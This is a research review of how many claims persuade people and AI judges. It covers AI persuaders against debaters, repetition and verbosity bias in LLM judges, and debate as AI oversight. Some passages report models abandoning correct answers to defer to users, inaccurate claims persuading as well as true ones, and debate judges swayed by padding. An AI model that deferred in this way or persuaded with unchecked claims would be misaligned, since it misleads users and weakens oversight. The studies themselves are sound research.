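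In a fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had previously raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence. The AI's instructions in this experiment were to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, so it tested one information-heavy approach to fundraising and doesn't show how the number of facts affects giving.

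### An AI held to human length and speed

The debaters averaged 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds to write one, while the AI averaged 294 words and answered in less than a second. To test how much these differences mattered, the researchers randomly assigned some participants to an AI that had to wait about 92 seconds before replying and write messages about as long as the debaters'.

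Getting the length right took some care, because models follow a word limit only loosely. The researchers reset the limit every day to correct for earlier overshooting or undershooting, with the formula

next target = (E − p·M) / (1 − p)

where E is the length they wanted, M is the model's average so far and p is the share of the conversations already collected. If they wanted 51 words and the model had averaged 57 over the first half, the target for the rest would be (51 − 28.5) / 0.5 = 45. The final average was 55 words.

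The limits reduced the AI's effect by 4.2 points (2.8 to 5.5). Its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 (−1.7 to 1.6). The number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

Participants also rated their partner afterwards. Limiting the AI lowered their ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned by nearly 12 points each. Ratings of how enjoyable the conversation was and how well the partner understood them fell by 6 to 7 points, and the AI seemed more human with the limits than without them. This is what one would expect if the limits mainly reduced the information participants received.

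### What was randomised and what only went together

People were randomly assigned to the limited AI, so the limits caused the 4.2-point loss. But the limits made the AI write fewer words, make fewer claims and respond more slowly, and the experiment can't show how much each change contributed. Testing a length limit alone, or a delay alone, would help separate the effects. To isolate the number of claims, an experimenter would have to keep length and delay fixed and vary only how many claims the AI made.

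Limiting the AI cut the length of its messages by a factor of more than five and the number of its claims by a factor of three. If conversations had similar numbers of messages, the limited AI made about 1.7 times as many claims per word, yet it was less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues use "claim density" to mean claims per conversation, which fell.

The evidence about the number of claims is correlational. The researchers divided the first two experiments into 13 conditions, such as a group of debaters or a particular model, and compared the average number of claims in each with its persuasive effect. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts as an equal step, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect (R² = 0.89). The researchers did not assign the number of claims in these conditions, and persuaders who make many claims may also know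 the subject better, write more clearly or answer objections more fully. The correlation is also based on only 13 data points, and the identical R² for human persuaders alone seems to be based on just four groups.

Longer conversations usually contain more claims, so the researchers put the number of words and the number of claims into one model. Persuasion was more closely associated with the number of claims. The AI had no remaining advantage once they accounted for claims, which fits the idea that the number of claims explains most of its lead.

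The number of claims is a poorer guide to persuasion when comparing human debaters with the AI. Coaching added about 1.6 claims to a debater's conversation, an increase of 54 percent, which implies that debaters went from roughly three claims to four and a half. The limited AI made about 12 and persuaded no better than the coached debaters. Going from 12 claims to 37 added 4.2 points, but the gap between four and a half and 12, which is nearly as large in proportion, made no measurable difference. Skilled people may get more out of each claim than a model does, for instance by choosing the one that answers what the other person has just said. Or waiting a minute and a half for a short reply from the AI may have put people off, regardless of the claims it made.

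### Accurate and inaccurate claims

The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims did (R² = 0.75 against 0.89). Hackenburg and colleagues take this to suggest that the number of claims persuades people, whether or not the claims are true. The difference is weak evidence, because a model must also judge whether each claim is accurate, and errors in that second judgement would lower the R² for accurate claims even if accuracy mattered. However, Hackenburg and colleagues also found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, as in 2025.

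Participants whose partners made a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to feel that the partner had lied or made things up (the correlation was 0.05). They also felt they had learned as much as participants whose partners were more accurate.

A participant who examines every claim closely but can't look anything up will accept convincing made-up claims along with the true ones, just as a reader may accept made-up evidence in a strong exam argument. The findings on accuracy therefore don't show whether people were thinking about the claims or counting them.

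People resist misleading arguments better when they already know the answer. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people answer quiz questions while a partner, either a paid human or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued for the right answer or the wrong one. People scored 70 percent on their own, 62 percent when a human misled them and 55 percent when Claude did. But when someone stayed at least 80 percent sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed Claude less on later questions (60.5 percent of the time, compared with 72.6 percent). A participant who hears 37 claims about housing policy has fewer chances to notice when the persuader is wrong.

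### Three explanations for the effect of number

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations for the link between the number of claims and persuasion, and say that their data can't distinguish between them. Each claim may add a little to the persuasive effect. A longer list may be more likely to include the argument that a given person finds convincing. Or people may treat the number of arguments as a cue that the case is strong, as Petty and Cacioppo proposed in 1984.

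The explanations differ in what they imply about very long lists. If every claim added the same amount, persuasion would rise in a straight line. At the 2025 rate of 0.30 points per claim, making 25 fewer claims should have reduced the limited AI's effect by 7.5 points, but the effect fell by only 4.2, or about 0.17 per claim. The comparison is rough, because the models and control groups differed and the limits changed other things besides the number of claims, but it suggests that each extra claim adds less when there are already many.

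The second explanation predicts this. If each claim has a 5 percent chance of winning a person over, the chance that at least one of n claims does so is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

| Claims | Chance that at least one wins the person over |
|---|---|
| 12 | 46% |
| 37 | 85% |
| 62 | 96% |

The first 25 extra claims add 39 points and the next 25 add 11. The effect could also level off when people add up the claims, if the model uses its best claims first or people tire. It could level off when people treat the number of claims as a cue too, since 60 claims may not look much more impressive than 40. This levelling off is therefore better evidence against simple addition than for either of the other explanations.

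The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who were less informed about the issue and 5.4 among those who were better informed. Wood and colleagues' students were also more easily swayed by length when they knew little. This pattern could arise because people use the amount of material as a cue, or because they learn from it, since a fact is more likely to be new to someone who knows less.

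#### Confident wording

Liu and colleagues suggest a different reason for the AI's success. In their quiz, Claude persuaded more often than the paid humans and wrote about 70 words per question, compared with the humans' 14. But when the researchers put several features of the text into one model, words of extreme certainty, such as "completely" and "totally", explained a significant part of Claude's lead, and the number of words no longer did.

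Another model in the same paper does not fit this explanation well. DeepSeek v3 used such words more often than Claude and wrote more than three times as much as the humans, but it was not significantly more persuasive than the humans overall. In the 2026 experiments, the AI used fewer of these words than the human persuaders, and accounting for them did not reduce its persuasive advantage. Confidence may matter more in a quiz, where people choose between two answers in a short exchange, than in a 15-minute discussion about policy.

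#### The same number of claims, half the effect

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), groups that heard similar numbers of claims changed their opinions by different amounts, so the number of claims did not by itself determine the effect. In the study, 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot with the 2025 instruction to use facts, on 60 issues that had produced large effects in the earlier experiments. One group saw no notice, a second saw a label identifying the chatbot as an AI, and a third saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, including the goal of changing their opinion. The chatbot had no information about which group a participant was in.

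| Notice | Change in attitude (points) | Claims per message | Claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 | 2.00 | 8.0 |
| AI label | 13.1 | 1.98 | 8.4 |
| AI label, goal and instructions | 6.3 | 2.04 | 8.9 |

The AI label made no difference, probably because 98 percent of people without it already knew they were talking to an AI. Telling people what the chatbot was trying to do halved its effect, even though they chose to talk for longer and so heard slightly more claims. These people also reported arguing against it more in their heads, and 15.5 percent of them openly disagreed with it in the chat, compared with 7.1 percent of those who saw no notice.

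More claims therefore give a speaker more chances to persuade, but their effect depends on what people think the speaker is doing. This counts most against the simplest version of the cue explanation, in which people see a long list and infer a strong case. Someone who knows that the chatbot is collecting facts for one side has a good reason not to make that inference. But she has a reason to discount each claim on its own too, so the result is also consistent with the other two explanations.

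These counts also weaken the 2025 evidence that making many claims reduces accuracy. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used the same counting method and found almost three times as many claims per message as the 2025 average, yet 95.7 percent of them were accurate. The comparison is loose because they tested one newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra, and ran their fact-checks a year later, when the web contained different information. Still, a model can apparently make many claims with few errors, so the loss of accuracy in 2025 may have been due more to those models than to the number of claims.

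### Why earlier comparisons found no advantage

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons between language models and people from seven studies, with 17,422 participants, and found an average difference of g = 0.02, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. Given this result, it is surprising that an AI beat world-champion debaters. If attitudes varied as much in the 2026 experiments as in the disclosure experiment, where their standard deviation was about 27 points, the AI's lead over human persuaders was between about 0.15 and 0.30 standard deviations, above the top of that interval.

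Much of the difference probably comes from how the comparisons were set up. In seven of the 12, people read a single message, and in five of these it had fewer than 200 words. A model's ability to write 300 words in a second is of little use in one short message. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive in conversation than through a single 200-word message.

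The meta-analysis only weakly supports this explanation. Taken alone, the format made almost no difference. When Hölbling and colleagues accounted for format, AI model and topic together, the AI did 0.49 worse in single messages than in conversations. But they estimated five differences from 12 data points, and warn that their statistical model may be fitting noise.

The models in the meta-analysis were also older, since its search ended in May 2025 and the studies used models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The quality of the human opponents can't explain the gap, because the 2026 experiments used better ones. The meta-analysis shows that language models had no general advantage in persuasion that held in every format. A recent model could still have a large advantage when it has room to write and is told to use that room for facts.

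### Five to ten months later

Under Petty and Cacioppo's theory, the AI's effect should have faded faster than the human persuaders' if people were merely impressed by the number of its claims. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants in the three attitude experiments for their opinions again, and 2,782 answered.

| | Right after the conversation | Five to ten months later |
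|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) |

About 14 percent of the AI's effect remained, compared with about 5 percent of the human persuaders' effect. This difference is weak evidence that the AI's effect lasted better, because if 14 percent of the human persuaders' effect had also remained, it would be about 1 point, well inside the interval. But the AI's effect does not seem to have faded faster, and its lead over the human persuaders was still 1.5 points (0.5 to 2.4).

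This counts somewhat against the idea that number worked only as a cue. The conversations were also a poor setting for shallow persuasion, because participants spent a median of 14 minutes reading and writing replies, far more engagement than a student gives to a proposed exam ten years away. The prediction might still hold if people skimmed the claims. A fairer test would follow up people who talked to the limited AI and people who talked to the unlimited one, since they were assigned at random and the main difference was how much the AI could say.

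Most of the change was gone in every group, and after about four and a half months neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. One month after the first of the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained. The two results come from different models and samples, but together they suggest that a large part of the change fades within weeks and a small part lasts much longer. This fading does not help someone who has to reach a verdict right after hearing the arguments, because the effect is strongest then.

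## Tests of language models as judges of longer and repeated arguments

Language models did the persuading in the experiments on conversation, but they also serve as judges. Developers use them to grade other models' answers and use the scores to train new models, and legal scholars have discussed letting them help decide cases. Researchers have therefore begun to test models much as psychologists tested students, with repeated statements, longer lists of reasons and padded answers.

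A model might well respond differently from a student. An exam policy doesn't affect it, and it can still draw on the earlier messages when it gives its verdict, because they remain in its context window. But models learn from text that people wrote, and developers then adjust them to suit people's preferences, so a model could have learned to treat a long or familiar case as a good one.

### Posts that a model has seen before

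In *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (2023), Griffin and colleagues adapted Hasher's experiment for text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that the company has since withdrawn. They chose statements that were neither obviously true nor obviously false and had the model rate them for truth, importance, interest or sentiment. Repetition significantly raised the truth ratings but did not significantly change the other three, which suggests something like the illusory truth effect. If all four had risen, the model might just have been giving higher marks to anything familiar, which psychologists call a mere exposure effect when people do it.

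*Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) tested the same 100 statements on four newer models. Each model played a social media user and scrolled through five feeds of four posts, which it could comment on, share or ignore. One post appeared in every feed and the other fifteen appeared once. The model then rated the repeated post and three new statements from 1 to 7. Across different feeds, settings and attributes, the models gave 336,000 ratings. The table shows how much higher or lower they rated a repeated post than a new one.

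| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that only Gemma has a clear illusory truth effect, because repetition raised its truth ratings more than its other ratings. Repetition raised Qwen's importance ratings even more than its truth ratings, so they interpret its pattern as mere exposure. Llama rated repeated posts slightly higher for truth and lower for everything else. GPT-5-nano rated them slightly less interesting, and its changes in truth and importance were the only ones that were not significant.

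After five showings, Gemma and Qwen gained roughly a sixth of the rating scale, similar to the human participants in Hassan and Barber's study, who moved by about a seventh of their own scale.

#### Which statements gained most

Bouleimen and colleagues also fitted a line for each model and attribute, which predicts a statement's rating when repeated (r′) from its rating when new (r):

r′ = r + offset + (r − 4) · tilt

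The offset is the change in rating for a statement that the model rated as neutral (4, the middle of the scale) when it was new. The tilt is how much that change grows or shrinks for each point the first rating was above 4. For Gemma's truth ratings, at the more random of two settings, the offset was 0.868 and the tilt was −0.365.

| Gemma's truth rating when new | Predicted rating when repeated | Change |
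|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.60 | +1.60 |
| 4 | 4.87 | +0.87 |
| 6 | 6.14 | +0.14 |

A negative tilt means that repetition raised Gemma's scores most for the statements it had scored low when they were new. Qwen and Llama also had negative tilts for truth, while GPT-5-nano's offset and tilt were both close to zero. Some of the tilt may be an artefact, since a statement that happens to score unusually low when new will tend to score higher the next time anyway. But if the tilt is real, it is a problem for anyone using such a model to check facts, because posting a claim again would raise its score most when the claim is least plausible.

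The offsets also make Gemma's effect look less specific to truth. For a neutral statement, repetition raised its truth rating by 0.87, no more than it raised its importance rating (0.88). The difference between Gemma and Qwen appears mainly in the averages over all statements. That difference matters for theories of why models respond to repetition, but less for someone who wants a fair judge, because both models rated repeated claims about one point higher for truth.

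The surrounding feed and the statement each accounted for about a quarter of the variation in ratings. Repetition, the attribute and the choice of model together explained only 6.4 percent. The 336,000 ratings amount to fewer independent observations, because models gave almost identical answers when the researchers ran the same feed three times. The models had also commented on or shared some of the posts before rating them, so a high rating may partly reflect consistency with what they had already written.

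Gemma, Qwen and Llama are small models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Bouleimen and colleagues chose them because they are fast enough to simulate many users. GPT-5-nano is the smallest model in the GPT-5 family, which OpenAI released in August 2025. All four are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, and the results are too uneven to predict how those models would behave.

### Telling a model to use more arguments

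Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, had a model try to persuade a copy of itself of a false claim, such as that the writer Eugen Roth had worked in Paris rather than Munich. They tested eleven strategies and a version with no strategy on 1,919 facts. The strategies included giving a large number of arguments and repeating the claim. The table shows how often the copy adopted the false claim. The GPT-4o column is an average over four kinds of fact, weighted by the number of facts of each kind.

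| Strategy | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Falcon-3-7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 44% | 68% | 19% |
| Many arguments | 24% | 48% | 70% | 17% |
| High-quality arguments | 32% | 41% | 65% | 17% |
| Repetition | 26% | 55% | 73% | 23% |
| Easy, fluent wording | 41% | 53% | 76% | 30% |

More arguments helped slightly with two models and hurt slightly with the other two. Repetition helped with three of the four, by as much as 11 points for Qwen. Fluent wording helped with all four. Fluency is also the usual explanation for the illusory truth effect in people, but a model has no obvious feeling of ease to mistake for truth. It may instead have learned that true statements tend to be well written.

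This is only a weak test of whether the number of arguments matters. Each model wrote the messages as well as reading them, so a low figure might mean that it resisted long lists or that it wrote poor ones. The researchers did not report how many arguments the messages contained. The example they print suggests that some lists were irrelevant. Its arguments that Roth worked in Paris were mostly about the city's art, architecture and fashion, which are not evidence that he worked there. GPT-4o rejected that list but accepted a similar one for the claim that a British artists' society had Thai as its official language.

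### Rebuttals with more reasoning

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested length with better control over who wrote each argument. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, medicine and logic, and collected cases in which two models reasoned to different answers. They then challenged each model with the other's answer, accompanied by all of the other model's reasoning, about half the sentences of that reasoning, or no reasoning.

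| What the model received | Gave up a correct answer for a wrong one | Gave up a wrong answer for a correct one |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 45% | 66% |
| About half the reasoning | 34% | 52% |
| Answer only | 16% | 32% |
| Both answers side by side, as a judge | 31% | 56% |

When a challenge argued for a wrong answer, the models were almost three times as likely to abandon a correct answer if the challenge included full reasoning as they were if it gave only the answer. Full reasoning also doubled the rate at which they corrected their own mistakes. The gap between the two columns, which shows how well the models told good challenges from bad ones, grew from 15 points with the answer alone to 21 with full reasoning, so they were not simply giving in to length.

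These figures are averages, and the models differed widely. GPT-4.1 gave up 24 percent of its correct answers when it read the full reasoning, and about 10 percent when it read either half the reasoning or the answer alone. Llama-3.3-70B gave up 80 percent with the full reasoning and 35 percent with the answer alone.

A longer rebuttal might win because it is longer or because it is better. Kim and Khashabi had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, score the quality of both sides' reasoning in 319 of the full challenges. When the challenged model changed its answer, the rebuttal scored 0.9 points higher than the model's original reasoning on a 25-point scale. When it did not, its original reasoning scored 2.6 points higher. This gap is about half a standard deviation, so quality mattered. But the researchers did not hold length constant, and the scoring model may have favoured longer reasoning.

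The most effective challenge gave no reasoning. When the researchers simply stated the rival answer, as a user might in a chat, models abandoned 76 percent of their correct answers. This looks more like deference to the user than judgement, and a side-by-side comparison supports that reading. When models judged the same two arguments together, without knowing that one came from a user who disagreed with them, all eight except GPT-4o mini adopted the challenger's answer less often than in conversation, and they distinguished right answers from wrong ones slightly better. Someone who wants a model to weigh a long argument fairly would do better to present it as one of two arguments than as an objection.

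All eight models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025.

### Twenty judges of hard legal cases

The most direct evidence about the number of arguments comes from *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026). The researchers took 15 appeals from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales in which the real judges had disagreed. Four models wrote submissions of up to 300 words for each side. The researchers then drew pairs of opposing submissions at random and gave the same pairs to 20 model judges. The judges were ten sets of two closely related models or settings, one of which did more reasoning before its verdict.

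Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted the separate arguments in each submission, and the averages ranged from 3.5 to 4.3 per advocate. The table shows how often the side with more arguments won, leaving out cases where both sides had the same number.

| Judge | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.6% | 44.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 45.5% | 48.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.2% | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 51.7% | 52.2% |
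| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.9% | 52.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 52.2% | 53.5% |
| GPT-5-nano | 53.1% | 54.2% |
| Mistral Small (Magistral for more reasoning) | 49.1% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 56.9% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6% | 58.8% |

A figure has to be about four points away from 50 percent to be statistically significant. By that standard, all four Qwen judges and GPT-5-nano at its higher setting favoured the side with more arguments, while Gemini 3 Pro at both settings and GPT-5.1 at its lower one favoured the side with fewer. Suttle and Lillis also ran regressions on the number of arguments in each submission. For the Qwen models, each extra argument multiplied the odds of winning by about 1.4, which would raise a 50 percent chance to 58 percent. For Gemini 3 Pro at its lower setting, one extra argument would reduce a 50 percent chance to about 44 percent.

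The 300-word limit helps separate the number of arguments from length, but submissions with more arguments usually had fewer words for each one. A judge who preferred fewer arguments may therefore have been rewarding depth. A lawyer limited to 300 words faces the same trade-off, but an AI persuader with no word limit does not.

The researchers did not assign the number of arguments, so another feature of the submissions could explain these results. Claude wrote the most arguments per submission and Gemini the fewest, so a judge that favored one advocate's style would appear to be influenced by the number of arguments. Gemini 3 Pro's preference for short lists could even be a preference for its own writing.

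Arguments are also hard to count. Two research assistants gave the same count for only one of 50 submissions, because one assistant split points more finely than the other. Claude's counts correlated at 0.55 with the final human counts. Such errors make any real effect of the number of arguments look smaller, so the modest figures in the table may understate it.

Suttle and Lillis chose cases without an agreed answer, so their results cannot show whether the Qwen judges were wrong to favour longer lists. Judges given identical material did, however, differ in whether they favoured longer lists. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were among the strongest models available in late 2025 but are now several releases behind. In this group, the stronger models were less inclined to favour longer lists, though the small Mistral models showed no significant preference either.

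### Verbosity bias

Verbosity bias is a judge's preference for the longer answer when the extra length does not make it better. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues and Saito and colleagues reported it in models that graded text. Shen and colleagues found it the same year in reward models, which score answers so that developers can train another model to produce higher-scoring ones. Training with a biased reward model leads the other model to pad its answers.

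Measuring a judge's bias toward longer answers requires pairs in which the longer answer is known not to be better, such as pairs that people rated as equally good. *AudioJudge* (2025) used such pairs of spoken answers and found that every audio model it tested preferred the longer one. The bias barely changed which systems ranked highest, because only about a fifth of all the pairs were rated equal and the long answers did not come mainly from one system.

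Another way to test how length affects judges is to pad a short answer. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), researchers gave judges some pairs in which one answer contained filler and others in which one answer was cut short. They checked which answer in each pair was longer, as well as counting how often a judge chose the first or the second, because many judges favour a position. Most models preferred longer answers, and only Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones overall. Claude and GPT-4o marked padded answers down but still preferred complete answers to truncated ones, which is roughly what a careful human grader would do.

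#### When the bias runs the other way

A judge can also be biased against length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. It measured how often each model scored the correct solution above an incorrect one, both when the correct solution was concise and when it was at least two or three times longer. It then repeated the test after a correction meant to remove the influence of length.

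| Reward model | Correct solution concise: before → after correction | Correct solution long: before → after correction |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of these designs, shows the classic bias towards longer answers. It did well only when the correct solution was long, and it did no better than chance once the correction removed that advantage, so its apparent skill at spotting correct maths came mostly from this bias. The other four did worse when the correct solution was long. Their developers may have trained them too strongly against padding, although the results do not show the cause. The correction recovered most of the lost accuracy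 for three of the four and barely reduced accuracy when the correct solution was short.

Newer judges seem to do better still. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, for verbosity bias on MT-Bench, a common set of test questions. The highest score was only 0.010, from GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model. The newest of these judges are more recent than any in the other studies described here, and much closer to today's best models. But the researchers used only one set of grading instructions and one fixed difference in length, and they warn against concluding that the bias has gone.

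A judge without the bias can still be a poor judge. The same paper reports that Opus 4.6 scored 0.88 and GPT-4o scored 0.31 on JudgeBench, a set of hard comparisons. A score of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

#### Correcting for length

Some researchers accept that judges are biased and correct the results afterwards. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes the best-known method, which Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024. A regression estimates how much of a model's success in head-to-head comparisons goes with the length of its answers. In simplified form,

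log(p / (1 − p)) = q + b · d

where p is the chance that the model's answer wins, d is how much longer it is than its rival, b is how much the judge rewards length and q is what remains when the two answers are equally long. The corrected win rate comes from q alone. Suppose a model wins 60 percent of its comparisons, so the left side is 0.41, and its longer answers account for 0.30 of that. The remaining 0.11 corresponds to a win rate of 53 percent. Dubois and colleagues found that the corrected rates were harder to inflate by padding and agreed better with the rankings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers.

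This method's weakness is that it treats everything associated with length as bias. Longer answers often contain more useful information, and Hu and colleagues argued in 2024 that this is the main reason they win. If so, the correction removes some credit that the model deserved. Hu and colleagues instead compare answers of similar length, so that a model has to win on content.

Neither method would correct for the number of claims. One 300-word submission can contain three arguments and another six, and a judge with no verbosity bias could still favour the one with six.

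### Does a model have anything like low elaboration?

In the elaboration likelihood model, the number of arguments works as a cue when people lack the motivation or ability to examine them. Language models have no obvious counterpart to motivation, but they vary in ability and in how much work they do before answering. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before giving a verdict, and users can often set how many. A model that has to answer at once is the closest equivalent to a reader who only glances at a list of arguments.

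In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) argued with six models for up to four turns in favour of a false answer to a yes-or-no question. Repetition was one of their four types of appeal. After each turn they asked for a one-word answer and read it from the first token (word or piece of a word) the model would produce, so the model could not reason before answering. Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, abandoned correct answers on about 96 percent of the questions, usually after the first turn. GPT-4o mini did so on about 28 percent. Larger models were not reliably more resistant, as the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 abandoned correct answers more often than the 7-billion one (68 against 51 percent).

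Models gave way sooner when asked to state their confidence, whereas people who have to judge a statement when they first see it are somewhat protected against repetition in the short term. Huang and colleagues measured how easily models give way when they answer without reasoning. They did not compare these answers with reasoned ones, so their experiment does not show how much reasoning would help.

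Suttle and Lillis did vary how much the judges reasoned, and their table gives little support to the idea that reasoning stops a judge from favouring the side with more arguments. If judges used a longer list as a cue, more reasoning should have moved those who favoured it closer to 50 percent. Qwen3-32B moved about two points closer, but Qwen3-8B and GPT-5-nano moved further away. In eight of the ten pairs, the judge that reasoned more favoured the side with more arguments slightly more often. The average increase was about one point, which could easily be chance.

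There is slightly better evidence that reasoning helps weak models tell good arguments from bad ones. Suttle and Lillis used a rough measure of sensitivity to quality: how much each judge's verdicts depended on which advocate had written the submission. This sensitivity rose with more reasoning in several of the smaller judges, as the theory would predict, but the increase was significant only for GPT-5-nano in one of two versions of the test. When the researchers swapped the order of the two sides, GPT-5-nano also changed its verdict in 58 percent of cases at its minimal reasoning setting and 31 percent at its medium setting. A judge that chose at random would change its verdict about half the time, so GPT-5-nano's verdicts at the minimal setting depended little on the content of the arguments.

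More reasoning did not help the large models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which replaced Gemini 3 Pro in this part of the study, reversed 11 percent of its verdicts at both reasoning settings, and GPT-5.1 reversed slightly more at the higher setting (17 against 14 percent). But even the lower settings allowed a little reasoning, so the comparison did not include judging with none, which may be when a strong model is most likely to go by the number of arguments.

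None of these studies varied the number and quality of arguments separately, so they can show that some models favour longer cases, but not whether those models respond to the number of arguments or to their content. A proper test would repeat Petty and Cacioppo's 1984 design with models as judges, and switch their reasoning on and off. If nine weak arguments beat three only when the model could not reason first, the model would be using the number of arguments as a cue.

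## Debates in which the right answer was known

Most of the persuasion experiments gave people one side of a question that had no right answer. Researchers who study debate as a way of supervising AI instead give a judge both sides of a question whose answer the researchers know, and measure how often the judge chooses correctly. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that is right half the time. Debate is worth the extra effort only if judges are more accurate with it than with consultancy.

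Early results depended on what the judge could see. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, and that making the debaters more persuasive raised the judges' accuracy. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can read the text too, so some of it probably came from debaters giving the judge evidence from it. When the judge can't read the text, a debater who says more may just be passing on more of it. The harder case is a judge who already has the relevant facts, or can't check the ones she is given.

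### An extra reason in a detective story

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, gave one side of a debate more to say than the other. (They are not the team that ran the quiz with Claude.) They used four short puzzles about the disappearance of a quarterback, a diamond necklace, a briefcase and a school trophy. In each debate, one model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect whom many readers of the original puzzle had found suspicious. Each side retold the story using facts that helped its case, made its accusation, and then answered the other side. Neither could invent evidence.

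The researchers wrote one plain debate for each of four stories, then altered one side's accusation and rebuttal in one of four ways: adding length, using heavy jargon, including a logical fallacy, or repeatedly returning to one fact from the opening. They made two versions of each alteration for each side, for a total of 4 × (1 + 4 × 2 × 2) = 68 debates. Because they altered the true side as often as the false one, they could separate the effect of the alteration from the effect of being right.

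They paid 400 people to judge one debate each, with a bonus of 50 cents for naming the culprit, and left out 31 who failed a check or read implausibly fast. To analyse the verdicts of the other 369, they fitted the model

log-odds of choosing side A = α + β · X

where side A is the side that spoke first, and X is +1 if the researchers had altered side A, −1 if they had altered side B and 0 if they had altered neither. The estimates were α = 0.448 and β = 0.366. Converted to percentages, these mean that 69.3 percent of judges would choose side A when it was the altered side and 52.0 percent when side B was. Half of that gap is the average shift towards the altered side, 8.6 percentage points (95 percent interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = .002).

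This is good evidence that presentation can change a judge's verdict even when an opponent is present, but the raw percentages are less consistent than the model's results.

| Debate | Judges | Chose side A |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side altered | 72 | 70.8% |
| Side A altered | 148 | 66.9% |
| Side B altered | 149 | 49.7% |

Altering the first speaker's case did not raise that speaker's share of the judges above its level in the plain debates. The whole shift came from altering the second speaker's case. This may be chance, since the figure for plain debates comes from only 72 people and could plausibly be off by 10 points in either direction. The first speaker may also have already persuaded most of the judges it could. In either case, a single figure of 8.6 points describes the two situations poorly.

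#### What the longer side gained

Extra length had the largest estimated effect of the four alterations, at 11.1 points (interval −0.8 to 22.3, p = .052). Running four such tests makes a chance finding more likely, so the researchers used the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests and here raised it to .209. Only 72 people judged a debate with a longer side, and the effect of length did not detectably differ from that of the other three alterations (p = .956).

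A larger sample would narrow the interval, but it would not show whether the longer side gained from having more arguments, more claims or more words, because it had all three. The researchers had given that side a second reason for the accusation and a second reason for the other suspect's innocence, each with supporting facts and a sentence explaining them. These additions took it from eight sentences to twelve across its accusation and rebuttal.

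In the necklace story, for example, the innocent suspect is Colonel Barrow. The main reason to suspect him is that he had gone to a restroom from which he could see the necklace. The additional reason is that his baggy suit had large pockets. In a debate where the colonel's accuser had the longer case, one judge sided with the accuser and cited the pockets as more convincing than the marks in the bedroom carpet, which pointed to the real thief, a guest in pointed heels.

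That judge may not have used the length of the case as a cue. Large pockets are some evidence against a man suspected of pocketing a necklace, so someone who weighs the content will give them some credit. The selection of evidence misled the judge. The researchers had prepared two reasons for each accusation, but the opponent used only one.

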